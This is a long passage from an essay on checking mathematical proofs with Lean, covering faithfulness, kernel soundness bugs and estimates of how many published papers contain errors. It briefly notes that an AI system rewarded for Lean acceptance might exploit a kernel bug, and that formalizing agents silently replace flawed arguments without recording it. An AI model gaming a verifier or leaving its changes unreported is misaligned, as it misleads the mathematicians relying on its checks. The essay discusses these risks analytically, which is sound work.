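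Experts also have evidence for a theorem beyond its proof. If the classification of finite simple groups had missed one, somebody might have come across it. Ronald Solomon told the mathematics magazine Plus that if this happened, "a lot of us will be somewhat embarrassed". Nobody has found one, but this is only limited evidence that the list is complete, because new groups have been found after long gaps before. Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth nearly a century later, in 1965. A mathematician in 1960, judging from experience alone, might have thought the list of sporadic groups was complete when 21 were missing.

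Using a theorem in later work tests it in much the same way. Mathematicians have applied the classification in number theory, geometry and combinatorics, and if it were false, this would probably have led to a contradiction. But, as with Roby's theorem, using the statement gave them no reason to reread a technical proof from 1986, and fewer and fewer people could have done so. In 2015 Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the subject in depth.

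These protections do not always work. A gap in the earlier polynomial test spread through four later results. MIP\*=RE survived, but its authors had to replace a theorem it relied on with a weaker one that was still strong enough. A published theorem can also be false, as the stability theorem for the Higgs potential was. Famous results probably last because many people have reasons to repair them. An obscure theorem has no such support, and a new proof by an AI system would have none either, at least until other people had used the result and looked for other ways to prove it.

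### Repairs that nobody reports

Formalizers may also report so few broken proofs because an agent that can't follow the published argument can find a different one, and the finished code will look the same as if nothing had gone wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between producing some Lean proof of a theorem and translating a text faithfully. Producing a Lean proof does not show that the written proof was correct. They argue that, for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

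The records of the other projects suggest that silent repairs are common. Nie and colleagues say that their system resolved most problems automatically and recorded them only in its logs, where they later found Peterfalvi's missing condition. In the MIP\*=RE project, agents had fixed the m = 1 inequality by 22 April and the missing factor of k by 27 April. The first gap notes date from 29 April, when the team adopted its rule about writing them. If the team had never asked for notes, the only record of both corrections would have been among thousands of changes to the code.

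It is hard to say how often this happened in the classification. Length is a crude test, because agents who had found a way around most of the literature should have written far less code. Axiom's formalization has about 2,900 lines of code per page of the original proof. Nie and colleagues, who worked through their two books section by section, needed about 1,450 lines per page for one and 3,560 for the other. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, has about 2,100 lines per page. These figures fit the claim that the agents followed the original proof, but they could not show whether the agents bypassed a few dozen pages of it.

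Unreported detours mean that the published counts are too low, so more of the original proofs may have been broken than anyone has reported. The detours don't cast doubt on the final theorems, because if the formal statement is right, Lean has checked a proof of it, whoever devised the argument. This strengthens the case that theorems outlast their proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code needs separate tests of whether its statements mean what they should.

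The same reasoning doesn't extend to the intermediate theorems. An agent that needs only a special case can prove it without discovering that the paper's general statement is false. The agents found the error in Huppert's list because they tried to prove the theorem as printed. The Fermat formalization proves some results only for Frey curves, so it doesn't check the general versions.

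## What a formal check can miss

When Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, a match known as faithfulness. Since we use formalization to measure how well referees do, mistakes in the formalization can make that measurement wrong.

Kevin Buzzard, writing on the Xena blog in November 2026, showed how easily a formal statement can go wrong. In ordinary notation, one of Buzzard's examples is:

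For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2. This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed. Someone trying to prove the theorem would soon notice the mistake, because the statement can't be proved. The mistake would be much more misleading to someone looking for errors in the literature, who could give a valid one-line formal proof that the statement is false, even though that proof would have no bearing on the theorem Wiles proved.

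### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem is correct because somebody checked it in Lean, especially if an AI system wrote the code.

Checking that the Lean statement matches the informal one guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard says this is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it gets harder when the library lacks definitions the theorem needs. For example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence for the statement.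 This is reasonable, because if Axiom had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it covered extra groups, since adding groups to the list only makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it.

Buzzard asked the same question about the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results with Lean code, he found about 38, or 13%, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. The mismatch doesn't mean the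 38 papers are wrong, but anyone who assumed that Lean had checked their main theorems would be mistaken.

One test is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without reporting an error. This rules out code that only looks like a proof, but it can require a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

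Code can compile without proving the theorem as stated. An author can leave a step unproved with a placeholder, or add an extra axiom, as the formalizers of divided powers openly did. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also warns that a file can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't.

Volunteers tested Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis for problems that a formal check can miss. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland also confirmed that 8,322 files from mathlib were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the library's definitions. Other volunteers wrote a separate file containing only mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. According to the Lean and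 Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

Buzzard's remaining question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Until 2026 this might have seemed a remote worry.

### Mistakes in the kernel

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a proof assistant accept an invalid proof. Even one can be serious, because anything follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later another user traced the problem to the kernel and reported it. The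 developers had a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. He said the bug was in the program, not in the logic behind it.

Hales gives a reason to trust Lean's logic. Lean uses type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. This offers mathematicians "some reassurance" that they lose nothing by changing foundations. The translations don't help with programming mistakes, which need a different remedy.

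The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else. In the Collatz case this failed at first, because a week-old version of a checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof. De Moura found that the two programs had unrelated bugs, and that the one in nanoda had already been fixed in its newest version. Because the false proof had needed a different bug in each program, he concluded that independent checking still works, but only if people keep their checkers up to date. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the relevant code, so it could not serve as an independent check on that part.

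By October Lean came with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche still isn't "bulletproof". Its proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and there could be bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce that risk, the developers made a second version in another language, Rust, and proved that it follows the same method. Alpöge's proof passed both versions, the official kernel and several others.

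*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year of the post, an AI-generated Lean proof will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds a flaw in it. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. The worry is reasonable for new AI proofs, because an AI system that gets credit whenever Lean accepts its code may find a bug instead of a proof. Lean's reference manual therefore advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

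Soundness bugs matter much less for the faults described in the earlier sections. Such bugs make a kernel accept invalid proofs, but formalizers mostly found those faults when they couldn't get a step accepted and then worked out why. For example, Gouëzel's objection to Shchur's inequality would hold even if Isabelle were full of bugs, because anyone can check it by hand.

### The theorem and its written proof

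AI agents can silently repair a flawed argument while formalizing it, so a theorem can have a valid formal proof even though the written one is wrong. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses "proof faithfulness" for the further requirement that the formal proof reach its conclusion the same way as the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues gave a school-level example of how a formal check can miss an error. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a bad proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the "translation" compiled would think the bad proof was correct.

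If a paper's argument is wrong, an AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it can succeed only by departing from that argument. This process therefore puts the most pressure on the system to replace the proofs with the most serious errors.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives, using bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the starting function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof sums a different infinite series and uses an extra derivative to make that series converge. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the lemma, though still strong enough for the main result. The paper and the Lean proof also use different formulas for a bound on the pressure and prove the bound by different methods.

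They show that Lean hasn't checked these passages as written, so a referee would still have to check them. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains a mistake. OpenAI had described its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which is a weaker claim than saying the code follows every argument.

To test a written argument, a formalizer has to follow it closely. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* describes a system that does this for proofs in Euclidean geometry by splitting each proof into parts before translating it. A faithful translation should get stuck at any gap in the written proof, which makes it much more useful for judging referees than a translation that departs from the argument. But proofs in Euclidean geometry are very different from those in modern research papers.

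### Can a machine check the translation?

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that using another program to compare the paper with the code only moves the problem. To check mechanically that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, we would need a formal version of Q, say S′, and then we would have to ask whether S′ is faithful to Q. At some point a person has to judge that a formal statement means what it should, so faithfulness can't be proved in the way a theorem can. An AI system can still provide useful evidence by reading the paper and giving an opinion on whether the code matches it, as a person would.

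Bastounis and colleagues make a stronger claim, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their theorem concerns an imaginary textbook with a list of all the polynomials that have whole-number coefficients and a fixed number of variables. The textbook picks a polynomial p and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no such N, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always give a solution. Lean can nevertheless accept a translation. Its function for finding the smallest natural number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1 and the algebra works.

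Bastounis and colleagues consider this a mistranslation and hold that a trustworthy translator would have refused to translate the passage. To know when to refuse, the translator would have to determine whether N exists for every polynomial on the list. The researchers prove that no algorithm can do this when k is at least 9, even if it is given correct answers to the halting problem. That problem, which no algorithm can solve, is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. They then complicate the definition of N by alternating "for every" and "there exists". Each extra layer makes the task harder, without limit. "Any computational problem" in their claim means any problem with a fixed place in this hierarchy of difficulty.

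The theorem assumes a translator that must translate every passage of this kind correctly. It also assumes that a translation is unfaithful if it gives a value to something that doesn't exist. No human translator is likely to meet this standard either. In practice, someone who didn't know whether N existed could write "if N exists" in the formal version, or ask the textbook's author for a proof. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one will make mistakes in ordinary papers.

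A person can often check a short statement directly, however long the proof is. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, but the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in mathlib, where experts had examined it. This works less well when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, or when someone wants to know whether every lemma in a book is correct.

A project by Meta suggests that the practical problem is serious. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into around 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists this among the milestones of autoformalization, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who opened the files and were much less impressed. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized. Jack McCarthy examined that book and couldn't find any that were formalized accurately. Meta had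 checked its translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. The project gives a stronger reason than the theorem does for people to read AI-written statements before relying on them.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Some critics think formal checking is the wrong measure of a proof. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, simplifying and using it. A long mechanical proof that nobody reads never goes through this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. They say an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", and that publishing hundreds of them wastes the limited attention of the people who would have to make sense of them.

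One of their reasons is that definitions change as mathematicians argue about them. Euler's formula says that if a solid has V corners, E edges and F flat faces, then V − E + F = 2. This is true of the solids Euler had in mind, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled which solids the formula was about. A proof assistant could have checked the formula for any one definition of a solid, but Euler would still have had to choose the definition.

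Fukui agrees that acceptance is social but says the social part has moved from the proof to the statement. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a certain line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function has no value at the point 1, but Lean has to assign one anyway. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had chosen deliberately. If it had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Other mathematicians worked out that the value was about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes the point. People did this careful reading years before Alpöge's proof existed, and they only had to do it once.

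DeMillo and Lipton also object that trusting a proof assistant means trusting its kernel, then the software that built the kernel, and so on without end. They cite the Collatz episode and say that the independent checkers failed because of "shared architectural blind spots". That is true of lean4lean, but de Moura's account shows that nanoda failed because of an unrelated bug. They are right that some trust is always needed. Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Believing a referee is also an appeal to authority, though, and a referee's private reading is much harder to repeat than a kernel's check.

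Their best point is that a kernel's verdict is only a yes or no, while mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the idea elsewhere. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered all the mathematics around the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so much work remains after the check. But a yes or no is what we need to find out whether a referee was right about correctness. The social process also has a mixed record on correctness, since it didn't catch the broken 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Axiom's agents found.

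### Reading the earlier cases again

A formal counterexample refutes a published theorem only if the formal statement is faithful to that theorem. Tooby-Smith's counterexample to the stability theorem for the Higgs potential clearly meets this condition, because it consists of two short formulas that anyone can try by hand, and the physicists accepted it. The missing subgroup in Huppert's textbook is just as easy to confirm. Axiom's counterexamples to the assertion in the 1986 proof require more trust in the formalizers, because checking them properly also means checking the definitions behind them.

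A formal proof of a theorem doesn't by itself show that the published argument was correct. Gonthier's formalization of the four colour theorem, for example, was based on a later proof than Appel and Haken's, so it didn't test theirs.

These problems can push error counts up or down. A formalizer who misreads a statement can make a correct paper look wrong, while an AI system that finds a different proof without reporting it can hide an error in the paper. False alarms can be common, as with MIP\*=RE, where about half the gap notes did not trace back to the paper. Counting every note as an error would have roughly doubled the number of faults.

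## Estimates of how many papers are wrong

Hand formalization can't give an error rate, because nobody counted the proofs that passed. People who checked whole batches of papers have reported errors in anywhere from 1.5% to 100% of them. Most of this spread comes from what they counted as an error and whether anyone confirmed it.

### One careful reviewer

The oldest count relies on one reader, George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who wrote for Mathematical Reviews, which publishes reviews of papers that journals have already accepted. Few of its reviewers read papers closely, but Bergman did, and he found errors in many of them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later made the count from his reviews in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). Lamport counted a false statement in a proof or result as an error only if the author thought it was true, which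 excludes misprints. He also tried to exclude mistakes that were easy to correct.

Of the 84 papers Bergman reviewed, 28 (a third) contained an error. If we treat the papers as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well) runs from 24% to 44%. A stated result was wrong in 11 papers (13% of the 84), and the other 17 had errors only in a proof.

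For about ten years, Lamport said in talks that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologized and corrected this to a third containing incorrect proofs or theorems. The original claim overstated the number of papers with incorrect theorems by a factor of about two and a half.

The sample is also narrow, since Bergman reviewed papers in his own field, ring theory. Lamport (2022), in *Making Math More Rigorous*, applies the figure of a third to all refereed mathematics. He says he knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but that isn't evidence that they are the same. The errors were not all independent either, since two of the false results relied on other papers in the sample that Bergman had found to be wrong.

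Lamport is somewhat reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because he couldn't decide about one review the second time and called it error-free so that the totals would match. Still, unlike in most later counts, every paper had passed a journal's review, and a specialist in the subject had found each error by reading.

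### Two batches checked by computer

The highest rate comes from research on programming languages, where Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012) found mistakes in all nine papers they checked from a 2009 conference on functional programming. For *Run Your Research*, they rebuilt the papers' models in Redex, a language for writing down the rules of a programming language so that a computer can run them. This takes much less work than a formal proof, and they say that writing a model in Redex is often no harder than typesetting it.

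Nine papers is a small sample, but the lower end of the interval is still 70%. The result is less alarming than it looks because a single mistake of any size was enough for a paper to count. The result also fits Manuel Eberl's remark that formalizing almost any non-trivial proof will uncover something. Klein and colleagues had good reason to look hard for mistakes, since they also wanted to show that Redex is useful.

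In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote out in Lean the statements, but not the proofs, of the main theorems from 50 papers. They drew these from the 207 papers that the Annals, one of the best journals in mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026. They mostly chose papers whose theorems were easy to state in Lean, and did not select papers for being famous or suspected of errors.

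AI audits followed ten months of writing and reviewing by hand. They checked for places where the Lean statement was wrong or didn't match the paper. The audits found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers. For seven, they found that the published theorem was false as printed because it left out a condition. For the remaining 11, the mistake was in the Lean version.

So 14% of these main theorems were literally false (interval 7% to 26%). But Browning and colleagues describe essentially all of the slips as trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. When ℓ = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the bound fails. The paper should have said that ℓ is at least 2, and any reader who noticed would readily add this.

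By October 2026, other teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. At least 80% of the main theorems are therefore true with the missing conditions added. The other ten may well be true too, but publication in the Annals doesn't guarantee it. Bernstein lists a theorem that the Annals published in 1999 and its author, Semyon Alesker, retracted in 2007.

This is good news about the theorems, but it doesn't test the arguments the referees read, since a Lean proof can use a different argument. The choice of papers may also make the journal look more or less reliable than it is. The batch includes eight of the 13 papers on combinatorics and none of the 16 on Lie groups, where even stating the theorems in Lean is hard.

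### DeepMind's Formal Papers

The largest batch by far is *Formal Papers*, which Google DeepMind released in early December 2026. It collects papers in mathematics and computer science that AI systems, including Gemini 4, have rewritten in Lean. A Czech news item, miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, puts the collection at 25,031 papers, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside survey that found 27,939. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that the AI marked a key result as refuted in 1,109 of the records. That is 4.4% of the smaller total or 4.0% of the larger one.

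Each of these marks starts with the AI translating a theorem into Lean. If the AI can't prove the statement, it may look for a counterexample and have Lean check it. Google DeepMind warns that a mismatch between a paper and its Lean version does not prove an error in the paper. It lists the faithfulness of the translations among the things that "remain experimental and require human verification". The records are tagged "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that AI agents had reviewed the work and nobody had yet asked the papers' authors.

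When a proof needs a well-known result that nobody has formalized, the AI adds the result as an axiom, which DeepMind calls a "megatheorem". If the AI states a megatheorem wrongly, anything that depends on it may also be wrong.

With so many papers, sampling error is negligible, and the main uncertainty is how many of the 1,109 marks are correct. The Annals batch allows a rough estimate. AI audits raised significant problems with 18 papers in that batch, but only seven of these were problems with the paper itself. At the same rate, about 430 of DeepMind's marks would correctly indicate something wrong in a paper. That is less than 2% of the collection, and many of those errors would be trivial. The share of correct marks could be lower than in the Annals batch, because specialists had written and reviewed the Annals statements by hand before the audits began.

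FormalConjectures, another collection of Lean statements, contains mostly open problems. Browning and colleagues note that it has 3,604 statements and has needed 511 fixes for statements that didn't express the intended claim, or about one fix for every seven statements. If AI translations are wrong anywhere near that often, bad translations alone could account for all 1,109 marks.

Some of the marks look like real faults. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI flagged this because a function can keep falling towards zero without reaching it, as e^(−x) does. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems, so this was a fillable gap.

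Two other marks concern refereed work and would be more serious if they hold up. A 2025 paper in the Journal of Modern Dynamics says that certain averages approach 1, but according to the AI's report their real part stays at one half. The AI offered a repair for this, but not for several other problems it reported in the same paper. A paper at ICALP 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, adds a rule to a system of proof rules and says that this makes the system more powerful. The AI objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones, and disputes three of the paper's claims on this basis. Experts in each subject would have to settle both cases.

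About three quarters of the records include remarks on smaller differences between the paper and the Lean version. The collection could give an estimate of 4% or of more than 70%, depending on which of these labels count as "wrong".

### Searching for counterexamples

An AI system can also look for errors without writing any Lean. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes such a search in the Proofs and Prompts post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to pick out the main theorems of papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers without refereeing, and to search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity. Gehrunger doesn't say whether people did the verifying.

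The post gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of papers:

| Finding | January 2025 – July 2026 | August – September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Clear intent, but false as written | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

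The estimate depends heavily on how serious an error must be to count. Among the earlier papers, 64% had a counterexample of some kind, 36% had one that amounted to more than careless wording, and 6% had a major error.

The rate fell from 6% to 1.5%, but the later figure represents only two papers. Its interval is 0.4% to 5.2%, compared with 4.4% to 8.0% for the earlier figure. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 3% of the time. The change across all grades is much harder to attribute to chance, because the share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%.

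Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors now check their papers with AI and fix the errors it finds before posting. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged using AI. Gehrunger also raises the possibility that models are worse at spotting errors in arguments that a model helped write, in which case some of the errors would still be there.

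A search for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems, so it would not have caught Shchur's faulty proof of the Morse lemma. In Bergman's reviews, errors only in the proof outnumbered false results 17 to 11, so the 6% figure may leave out more than half of the serious errors.

### Other AI audits

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five. If "a few dozen" means 36, the rate of papers with confirmed mistakes is 14%, with an interval from 6% to 29%.

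One of the five was a 2023 paper co-written by Castillo-Ramirez. A subtle calculation in it had long been a worry, and the co-author had already found the same mistake. The theorem still seems to hold, but in some of the other papers the AI found real counterexamples to stated theorems. These are quick to confirm, since checking that a lemma fails for n = 2 takes a few minutes, while checking a whole paper can take weeks. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it passed.

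Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested their audit more thoroughly than anyone else here. They drew 2,500 refereed papers at random from two large AI conferences and a journal. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes. A second pass removed false alarms and marked potentially substantive mistakes, those that could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers (2,481) and at least one potentially substantive mistake in about 27%.

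Not all of these errors are in proofs. Mathematical mistakes, including typos in equations, made up 54% of the total. One substantive mistake overstated the size of a dataset, giving 30 million pairs of items instead of about 0.3 million. Another was in a theorem stating that a method for summarizing networks gives every network a different summary. The proof assumed that two networks with the same summary must have the same end points, but the summary records only a collection of values, not which point each value came from. Only the second of these mistakes resembles the faults a mathematical referee looks for.

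The researchers themselves checked 316 mistakes the system had reported in 60 papers, each with at least one potentially substantive mistake, and confirmed 263 (83%). To measure how often the system missed mistakes, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

We can use these checks to roughly adjust the 27%. The system had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and people agreed with 62 of those labels. If each affected paper has just one such mark, that mark has about a 68% chance of being both a real mistake and a substantive one (0.83 × 62/76), which lowers the 27% to about 18%. If the system also missed 40% of the papers with a substantive mistake, the true rate would be about 30% (18% ÷ 0.6). These corrections can therefore change the estimate a lot in either direction, and an audit that corrects only for false alarms will underestimate the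 rate.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) shows what can happen without such checks. Rivin used GPT-5 and Claude to audit arXiv papers in several fields and reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. The totals don't agree: the abstract mentions more than 37,000 papers and the conclusion more than 65,000, but the field figures add up to 48,996, with errors in 4,917 of them. Rivin also gives category theory a rate of 6.1% in one place and 0% in another.

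The system compared each paper's argument with one of its own. Rivin counts seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but for four of them the verdict was "both wrong", meaning the system's own argument had failed too. Rivin describes no systematic check of the results by people. The overall rate of 10% is therefore the share of papers the system flagged, and we have no good way to turn that into a rate of real errors.

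### Comparing the rates

| Source | Papers | Refereed? | What counts as wrong | Rate | 95% interval | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 9 | Yes | Any mistake | 100% | 70–100% | The researchers |
| Lamport | 84 | Yes | Serious error in a proof or result | 33% | 24–44% | An expert reader |
| Lamport | 84 | Yes | Incorrect result | 13% | 7–22% | An expert reader |
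| Browning and colleagues | 50 | Yes | Main theorem false as printed | 14% | 7–26% | The formalizers |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 | Yes | Potentially substantive mistake | 27% | 25–29% | The researchers, for 60 papers |
| Proofs and Prompts | 656 | No | Counterexample to a central claim | 6% | 4–8% | Not stated |
| Proofs and Prompts | 137 | No | Counterexample to a central claim | 1.5% | 0.4–5% | Not stated |
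| Google DeepMind | 25,031 or 27,939 | Some | Key result marked as refuted | 4% | – | Nobody yet |
| Rivin | 48,996 | Mostly not known | Any error the system reported | 10% | – | No systematic check |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better with small counts than the usual textbook one. They account only for random variation in which papers were sampled, not for a biased choice of papers, false alarms or missed errors, so the narrowest interval in the table isn't necessarily the most trustworthy.

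The low rates for arXiv papers in the table do not show that unrefereed papers are better than refereed ones. Those rates come from a search that could find only false theorems and counted only the worst of them, whereas Bergman read the proofs. The most comparable refereed and unrefereed figures are probably Bergman's 13% for incorrect results and the 6% for major counterexamples, but even these differ in field, period and method. Lamport's figures also cover any result in a paper, while the counterexample search covered only main theorems.

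Bergman's reviews are still the best evidence of how common serious faults are in ordinary refereed mathematics, mostly because there is so little other evidence. The Annals batch suggests that false main theorems at the very top of the profession are much rarer than those faults, but it provides no evidence about how many proofs are broken.

### Why none of these rates measures refereeing

Most of the papers in these audits are preprints, so referees may not have approved them and might later have caught some of the errors. The preprints include both groups in the counterexample search, most of Rivin's papers as far as anyone can tell, and an unknown share of DeepMind's.

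The refereed batches don't solve the problem either, because they show only what was left after review. Suppose a share f of submitted papers is seriously flawed, referees catch a share d of those, and the journal publishes all the rest. The share of published papers with a serious flaw is then

f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

If a quarter of submissions are flawed and referees catch 80% of them, the share of published papers that are flawed is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. The share is the same if only 6.25% of submissions are flawed and referees catch none. Auditing published papers is therefore not enough to distinguish excellent referees from useless ones.

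### The same audit before and after review

Measuring the effect of refereeing would require running the same audit on each paper twice, once as submitted and once after the journal's decision. A rough version is already possible, because arXiv keeps earlier versions of papers, many of which later appear in journals. The Journal of Modern Dynamics case is a single-paper example, where the claim that DeepMind's AI disputes is also in the published version, so if the AI is right, the referees let an error through. But this method would miss the flawed papers that journals rejected, which are the referees' main successes.

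A proper study would need a journal's help. Researchers would audit every submission from a fixed period, including those the journal rejected, using the same model, instructions and definition of a serious fault. Experts who didn't know the journal's decisions would confirm the results. The researchers would then check whether the journal rejected each flawed paper, had it repaired or published it unchanged.

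Suppose a journal receives 400 submissions, of which 40 turn out to be seriously flawed. It rejects 22 of these, has eight corrected before publication, and publishes the other ten with their flaws. The referees appear to have caught 30 of the 40, a detection rate of 75%. But if the referee reports show that 12 of the rejections were only for lack of interest, the referees found the flaw in 18 of the 40 papers, or 45%.

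The study follows individual papers, which matters because comparing error rates before and after review can understate how many flawed papers review stops. Suppose the same journal published 150 papers in all. Review stopped three quarters of the seriously flawed papers, but the share with a serious flaw fell only from 10% of submissions to 6.7% of published papers, because the journal also rejected hundreds of sound papers. Someone who compared only those two rates would conclude that review removes a third of the errors.

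Even with 40 flawed papers, this study would leave a wide interval around 75%, from 60% to 86%. If about 6% of submissions have a major error, as in the earlier arXiv papers, finding 40 flawed ones would mean checking nearly 700, and experts would have to confirm each error.

The audit would miss some errors too. If it missed them at random, the estimate would still be about right, but AI systems and referees may well find the same errors easy. Suppose the audit notices 24 of the 30 faults that the referees stopped, but only four of the ten they let through. The referees' detection rate would seem to be 24 out of 28, or 86%, when it was really 75%. Planting known mistakes, as Bianchi and colleagues did, would help to show how large this effect is.

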